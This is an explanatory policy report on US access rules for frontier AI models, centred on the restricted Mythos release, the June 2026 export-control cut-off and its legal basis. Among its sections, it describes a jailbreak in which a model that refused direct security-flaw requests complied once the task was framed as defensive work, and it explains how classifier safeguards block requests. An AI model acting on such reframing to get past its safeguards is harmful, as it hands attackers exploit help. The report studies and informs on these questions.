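# Rules on access to frontier AI models: speed, transparency, stability and international cooperation

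## What are access rules for frontier AI models, and what should they achieve?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. An access rule is a rule, order or agreement that determines who may use such a model, in what form and from when. In the United States, the companies that build frontier models long made these decisions themselves, as part of product launches. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and withheld it from the general public. By the start of July, the US government had ordered a voluntary scheme for reviewing such models before release. It had also cut off access to two newer Anthropic models and then reversed that decision.

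People with access to a frontier AI model can include engineers at the company that developed it, a bank's security team with a special contract, subscribers using a chat window, and anyone who has downloaded the model's weights. For rule-makers, the most important difference between these kinds of access is how far each can still be revoked if something goes wrong.

### From internal use to open weights

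Internal use is the narrowest form of access. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model in April. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic describes holding a 24-hour review beforehand, its first of that kind, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. A developer can end internal use at any time, but outsiders usually cannot see when it begins, and a rule that applies only from release does not cover it.

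Trusted partners are vetted organisations that may use a model before, or instead of, the general public. They normally get hosted access, which means they use the model over the internet while its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on the provider's servers. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. The provider can monitor what partners do, limit what the model will do for them, or close their accounts. It cannot take back what partners have already learned or shut out users it does not know about. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and were still using it two weeks later. According to Fortune (2026), which relayed the report, one of them worked either for an Anthropic contractor or as one, and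 the group guessed the model's location using leaked knowledge of the company's habits. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has also offered a more limited form of access to a larger group of users. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5, a successor model, in the background and return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. Customers cannot prompt the model, so they cannot ask it for an attack.

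Members of the public get hosted access too, usually with heavier safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2, which vetted organisations use, and Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, are the same underlying model, with safeguards that block or limit Fable in risky areas. A rule that names only a model, and neither its safeguards nor its users, therefore does little to determine who can use which capabilities.

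The host keeps plenty of control at this stage. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, it can monitor and rate-limit use after release, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access or discontinue the model. Switching off a public model is technically easy but difficult in practice, because many people have come to rely on it and all legitimate users lose access along with the few dangerous ones.

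Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The developer loses each of those controls over every downloaded copy, as Toh and Jain point out, and the new holder can alter or remove the safeguards. A developer can take down its own download page but can't recall the copies, so any access rule for open weights has to take effect before publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, accepts that nobody can contain them after release and concludes that developers should open a model only on credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated.

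### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far of a developer choosing who gets access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. The company said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and that it first wanted to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models in this class.

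The stated reason was that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

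These are a company's statements about its own product, and some observers thought the affair was a publicity stunt. The best outside evidence is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, and no model had completed any at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether it could break into a well-defended system. The results still show a real capability, and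 many systems are badly defended.

No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. A footnote in its system card states that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework under which it manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic judged those risks to be low but withheld the model anyway because broad access might help attackers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice of holding models back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over worries about disinformation.

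Cyber capability made this kind of product decision a public question because it affects people who have never heard of Claude, such as those exposed by a flaw in the Linux kernel. The skill that lets a maintainer find such a flaw also lets an attacker find it, so the order in which organisations receive the model partly determines whose systems are repaired in time. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Early access was therefore a temporary head start, and one company decided who received it. Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in the first group.

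According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations without access spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be let in. By then, OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a less restricted version of its own GPT-5.5. Axios also pointed out that selective access keeps hacking tools away from criminals while letting both companies sell them to everyone else.

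### Who sets the terms, and by what means

By default, developers set the access rules for their models through contracts. Anthropic now uses written criteria, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for what applicants must prove at each of three levels of access, from ordinary defensive work up to authorised attacks on systems such as power grids. The company reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

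A developer's home government can intervene with or without a law. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to the Mythos programme, according to an anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). The reported reasons were security and a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint" and that its talks with the government were collaborative. On 2 June it announced the addition of about 150 organisations, after what it described as close collaboration with the government and others. It now reviews every application for the highest level of access with the US government.

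The state where the user lives has the cruder power to block a model. Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026) reported that the two countries blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexually explicit images of women and children. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, the three governments presented the blocks as conditional and said access would return once the companies complied with local law and put better protections in place. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported that access returned within about two weeks of the first block, after Musk's platform X agreed to safety measures. A state has far less power to make a foreign company give its people access to a model than to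 block one.

Governments have four main instruments for all this, and they differ in who has to wait.

- A licence forbids an activity until an authority permits it, so the developer waits. Export controls belong here: they require a licence before anyone gives a technology to foreign persons.
- Pre-release review means that a government or an approved evaluator tests a model before its general release. In Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary version. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out reading this as authority for mandatory licensing.
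- An emergency order restricts access first and leaves the full examination of the facts for later. Here the users wait. The Grok blocks worked like this, and so did the American cut-off of June 2026, although its legal form was an export control.
- A voluntary agreement binds only those who sign. On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. Developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

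Toh and Jain also consider who should sort models into levels of access. Developers do it quickly, but nobody checks them. Legislators have the authority, but they are slow and use coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain would give the job to independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes. This is reasonable in principle, but it depends on the institutes having enough staff to keep up and the government being willing to follow their findings.

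### Speed, transparency and stability

People on every side of these disputes say they want quick, open and predictable rules. Those terms are of little use without a way to check whether a given rule fits them.

Speed is the time from credible evidence of a danger to an effective remedy. Because this measure starts with evidence, an authority that never looks for danger can appear very fast. The forum members who reached Mythos Preview had two weeks with it partly because nobody could act until the intrusion was noticed. The remedy also has to work, and a same-day ban on a model that thousands of people have already downloaded would hardly reduce the danger. The time taken to lift a restriction after the danger has passed should also be measured, since every extra day restricts users needlessly.

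Transparency depends on who can learn the rule, the finding and the reasons, which may be different people for each. Anyone can read the procedure in Executive Order 14409, but the threshold of cyber capability that brings a model under it is classified. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may learn a finding that the public cannot. Sometimes even the company learns little. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter that led to the June cut-off gave no specific details of the security concern.

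Stability means that those affected can predict the next decision, even after a change of government. Rules can still change. One test is whether informed outsiders, given the rule and the facts of a new case, agree on the outcome. The April decision on Mythos Preview would probably have failed this test, since Anthropic's written policy did not require the restriction Anthropic imposed. Predictability is harder to maintain when governments change. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) recalls that the Trump administration rolled back its predecessor's worldwide licensing rule for advanced chips, and a later president could revoke Executive Order 14409 just as easily.

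The aims can also conflict, as speed and transparency do. If Anthropic had published full details of every flaw in April, anyone could have checked its claims at once, but attackers could have used the flaws before the patches were ready. For many of them, it instead released a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that can later prove a document existed without revealing its contents. Delaying disclosure this way has a modest drawback, which is that the public has to take the findings on trust until the details are released.

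Speed and stability conflict more directly, because a government that can act the same day can also change the rules without warning. Ten days after the executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models already in use.

The tension between transparency and stability is less obvious, since nobody can predict decisions under a secret rule. But a published threshold is informative only if it is precise, and precise thresholds soon become outdated. In early 2025, for example, a government could have announced that it would review any model able to complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could do at the time. A year later Mythos Preview completed most of them, and the government would soon have needed a harder test to tell the strongest models apart. A vaguer threshold, such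 as "models that pose a serious cyber risk", would have lasted longer but told developers much less.

All three also affect other states, because they depend on models that run on a few companies' servers under another country's law. A fast order in Washington affects a hospital or a utility in Europe the same evening. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June directive shut out cyber defenders from partner countries along with everybody else. Foreign governments also have no general way to see the classified threshold. RUSI contrasts that threshold with the European Union's powers to demand information and evaluate models, which are based on published law. Access is also unstable. The EU obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. At the G7 summit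 that followed, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners". CEPA warned that Washington could then grant or remove access at will, with allies competing for a place on the list.

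## What happened when the United States cut off two models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as are the 5.2 versions that followed. Fable 5 went to the public with the strictest safeguards the company had yet applied. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners received it, for defensive security work. Mythos 5 is a different model from April's Mythos Preview, though news reports often call both "Mythos". The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

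### From the release to the ultimatum

Officials knew the launch was coming. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours beforehand. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and met no objection. Anthropic itself goes further, saying it had the government's explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources who say officials had told the company this release would be the first test of the new executive order on voluntary review.

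The events that led to the cutoff began at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a cloud provider that sells Anthropic's models. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past some of its safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that had been arranged for another purpose. The officials suggested he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

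*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a slightly different account, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for problems, and the warning was less accidental than Nolan's sources suggest. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

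Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met with others in the morning. An administration official told Axios that the government then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Officials who spoke to Cai and Haslett said that when they asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, they heard he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon, other senior staff offered to talk in the meantime, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes. He then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials.

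An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) also attributes the deadline to a person close to the company. By that account, the deadline expired at about 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before any legal order existed. Withdrawing the models by then was voluntary, and Anthropic did not do so.

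### The letter and the shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported its main terms in an article that News Times republished as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but gave no reason to think that these two models posed such a risk. Members of Congress understood the letter to be an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s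 newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), no earlier export control had targeted specific AI models.

The order left Americans free to use both models. But US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the restriction also covered immigrants in California and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for everybody. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

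### Did Anthropic refuse to fix a serious flaw?

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, gave the government's case the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A White House official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another official complained to Axios that Anthropic had released Fable 5 knowing that someone could jailbreak it. That is true, but Anthropic had said so publicly at the launch. The company argues that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that the realistic aim is to keep them narrow or very difficult to find.

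Anthropic called the finding minor and the order a misunderstanding. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that, in the first call, the government only asked it to take the model down.

In both accounts, Amodei argued on the phone that the finding was not serious, and Anthropic kept the models online until the letter came. The accounts differ on whether he also refused to fix the problem. Nobody has published a record of the calls, so outsiders can't settle this. A developer could hardly train and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so if the deadline was as Anthropic's sources describe it, Anthropic could have fully met it only by withdrawing the models. A prompt promise to start on a fix might still have satisfied officials who felt dismissed.

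The severity of the jailbreak is easier to judge, although few outsiders have read the Amazon report. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, believes she is the only independent expert who has. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when asked directly to look for security problems. It complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary defensive work, and they turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs through several manual steps. Moussouris considers this a legitimate use that no developer could block without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic chose to show her the report,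 so her account calls for some caution, but it is specific and broadly matches the company's later description.

Anthropic also gave the same tasks to less capable models, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight models tested on that task produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code in its statement of 12 June, where it wrote only of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

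The result is strong evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the method, because the flaws were easy enough for ordinary models to find. The test can't show whether the same method would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". The officials who spoke to Fox Business said the workaround unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The government has published nothing to support that claim, and it looks exaggerated on the public evidence.

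Some of the disagreement is about what should count as dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, separates two tests. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or it can restrict any model that has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's comparison matters mainly under the first test. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second, since nobody can take back a capability after it has spread, and waiting for proof of novelty may mean acting too late. The second test would also catch nearly every frontier model. Yet officials did not restrict GPT-5.5, and one told Axios that other models fell short of the bar Mythos had set. That argument relies on novelty, so the government should have answered Anthropic's comparison, but it did not do so publicly.

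### How access came back

Negotiations started at once. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and the two sides held daily virtual meetings. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown took over from Amodei in dealing with Lutnick, which reduced the friction. Meanwhile, about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking for the controls to end. *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (Tom's Hardware) reports their argument that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

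On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 organisations, all American, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because the government knew who would be using it. On the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

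Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model from answering when a request or an answer looks harmful. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent, and it had already made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5. The new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted any fix would. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders can't work out how much the fix affects users.

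When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration in Anthropic's own test. If the test was right, the repair did little to keep this information from an attacker. The repair is useful because it closes a route that might have led to something worse.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This would be the most useful independent finding of the affair, but it reached the public through the company under investigation. It also fits badly with the government's account, since officials had found the old safeguards alarming on 12 June.

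Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. He wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Users worldwide could use Fable 5 again on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still talking to the government about access for its other domestic and foreign partners.

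Anthropic also published four commitments to the government:

- Before it broadly releases any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, chosen agencies will get the model and its safeguards for testing, with Anthropic engineers to help them.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It will also share its threat reports before publication and join the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the executive order.
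- It will create teams for joint security research and set aside a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic describes these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. They contain no dates, quantities or penalties, and bind only Anthropic. The company also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, so it is unclear whether the government made any of this a condition of lifting the controls.

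### Other explanations for the order

Many observers doubted that a narrow jailbreak was the whole reason. The most concrete other explanation is fear of Chinese access. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The article cites one anonymous source for this, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter in the talks about the jailbreak.

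An earlier dispute over a South Korean company is much better documented. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the US government had approved 111 organisations for early access. Anthropic then told officials that it had admitted about 50 more, and took several days to name them. One was a telecoms company that officials believed had ties to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Wired identified it as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. SK Telecom denies the ties. It earned roughly $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, though its parent group has large interests in the country.

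Sources disagree on how close this came to export controls. The White House told Axios that it had threatened them, Wired found that it had not, and a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Liccardo says that officials considered them but held off once Anthropic revoked SK Telecom's access. All agree that Anthropic did so before 12 June. The dispute probably made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic a few days later, but it can't explain an order against models that SK Telecom had already lost access to.

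Retaliation is harder to assess. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic had also lobbied against the administration's attempt to override state AI laws. These disputes gave the administration a motive, but no document or named witness links them to the June order. Sacks denied any link, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated". The government also lifted the controls within three weeks and asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, to hold back GPT-5.6. Both facts count against retaliation as the main cause, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

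Bad personal relations are a better-supported explanation, because officials complained about them. One told Axios, "They screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic could not make its models jailbreak-proof, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Talks went more smoothly under Brown, which fits this explanation.

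The administration first gave another reason for the order. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an administration official said that evening that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security systems. Repairing Fable 5 would not have met that condition. By the next day Sacks was saying that the issue "should be easily resolved" and that the next move was Anthropic's. The government never publicly reconciled the two explanations.

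### How well did the intervention work?

Both models became unavailable little more than a day after Jassy called Bessent, and few regulators in any industry can act that fast. But the order may have reduced the danger very little, since an attacker could still get the outputs in the Amazon report from GPT-5.5 throughout. Undoing the order took far longer. Selected American defenders waited two weeks for Mythos 5, and everyone else waited at least 18 days for either model. A Commerce Department spokesman described the two weeks before the partial exemption as quick. Some of that time was spent building and testing the classifier, but nobody has said how much.

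The order's weakest point was its precision. The government was worried about a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, but it also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and whose users Anthropic had vetted. It restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who might carry out an attack. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as written, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian hospital lost the model. In practice, the order removed a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The exemption of 26 June, which covered named organisations and their foreign staff, was much better targeted, and something like it might have been possible for Mythos 5 from the start.

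The public learned the terms of the order from Anthropic and leaked letters, and the reasons for it mostly from anonymous officials. There was a fair case for keeping the details of the jailbreak secret for a while, but it did not extend to the criteria for imposing and lifting the controls. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for those criteria in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. When the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear which changes had met the department's concerns. On 3 August five senators asked for the criteria again, in a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), and complained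 that the two sides had settled the matter "outside of public view".

As for stability, a developer that had read the executive order, notified the government of its release date and heard no objection would not have expected a worldwide licence requirement three days after launch. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the administration had scrapped an earlier scheme under which the Commerce Department collected developers' safety test results. That scheme might have revealed the disagreement before the model's public release. Anthropic's promise of earlier testing should make another such surprise less likely, at least for Anthropic, but Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". The closest thing to a general rule was an unnamed official's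 statement to Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later fits that rule, but other developers had no published text defining that level.

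## Does existing law let a government cut off access to a hosted model?

Lutnick's order of 12 June relied on export-control law, which developed around goods, software and technical know-how that leave the country. The law clearly lets the Commerce Department stop a company from sending controlled technology to China. It is much less clear that someone in Toronto who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. No court has decided the question, but the wording of the rules and the department's past practice mostly suggest that the person has not.

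### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover nearly everything in the United States and American products abroad, but an exporter needs a licence only where a further rule requires one. BIS usually does this by publishing a rule about a type of item, a country, a buyer or a use.

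An is-informed letter, like the one Anthropic received, is quicker. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used these private letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. BIS can send them without public rulemaking because its published regulations already provide for individual notices, so in theory a letter only applies an existing rule to a particular case. The 2018 Act also exempts most actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts review their decisions.

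The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* counts sending an item out of the country as an export. It also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. The June order covered foreigners inside the United States through this rule. A deemed export is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague there, that counts as an export to China under US law, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. A release happens when the foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange.

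### The two provisions in the June letter

Lutnick gave two legal grounds for the order, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under this regulation, BIS may require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of a military-intelligence end use in China, Russia, four other named countries or a further group that includes Iran and North Korea.

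The definition of that end use is narrow. It covers activities such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of a military intelligence service. A Russian military hacker's use of Fable 5 to break into a power company would meet the definition only if the work involved one of those items.

The government has a better argument about diversion, which the regulation also covers. Russian intelligence could open an account through a front company in Canada, so a ban on Russian users alone might achieve little. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but it calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. BIS also reviews licence applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That presumption is sensible for an arm of Russian military intelligence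 but odd for a British hospital, which suggests that the regulation was not meant to cover all foreigners.

Lutnick's other ground, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that a licence is required, on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. However, according to the text on FindLaw, this power covers only technology identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. The letter came three days after the models' release, which was too soon for a comment period, so the government would have to show that it had identified this kind of AI earlier. Neither Mayer Brown nor Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mentions that it had. The statute also requires the Commerce Secretary to consider restricted countries and likely uses and users when setting the level of control, but Lutnick's order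 treated Canada and Russia alike.

So § 744.22 might have supported a narrower order, aimed at particular countries and their intermediaries, and § 4817 a slower one.

### What did Anthropic export?

Even under a suitable provision, the department has to identify an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three candidates: the model's weights, its individual outputs, and use of the running model.

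The weights fit best, since they are the technology itself. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned, briefly put some of them on the control list. But a licence requirement for a hosted model's weights would affect Anthropic employees who work with them and are neither citizens nor permanent residents, not ordinary users, because the weights stay on the provider's servers. Rozenshtein notes that these employees may include some of the researchers the company needs to fix the problem.

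When a model is hosted, its outputs are a stronger candidate for export controls, because the provider sends them to the user. The regulations treat information necessary to develop or use a controlled item as technology, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) leaves room for this argument. It concluded that foreigners who use software on an American server receive no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

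The outputs theory is hard to apply here because Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular outputs. According to the Harvard essay, he did not specify which controlled items the models' answers would help anyone develop. Most answers have nothing to do with such items, and the regulations exempt published information, which would include a description of a publicly known flaw. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and an answer nobody has requested provides only potential access. Rozenshtein concludes that a blanket ban would have to be preventive, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could do so. The outputs theory might therefore justify an order to block certain answers, but it is a weak basis for withdrawing a whole model.

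The June order depended on the broadest theory, that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken nearly the opposite view of cloud computing for 17 years. BIS (2009) advised a company that selling computing power over the internet is a service outside the regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. A 2014 BIS opinion extended this reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading. Mayer Brown counts three such opinions, including one from 2011, and says companies have relied on them widely.

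The opinions offer less protection than they appear to, because the regulations bar companies from relying on an advisory opinion as a determination of whether an item is subject to export controls. The facts have also changed since the 2009 request, which concerned providers that could not see what their customers were running and customers who supplied their own data. Anthropic uses classifiers to monitor conversations, and its models supply knowledge the user may not have had. An AI that explains how to exploit a flaw is more like a consultant than a rented processor, but that is again a reason to control only some of its answers.

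The government's best argument for controlling access itself is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This transfers some of the original's capability without moving its weights. Anthropic has often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek do this to its models, so it would struggle to dismiss the danger in court.

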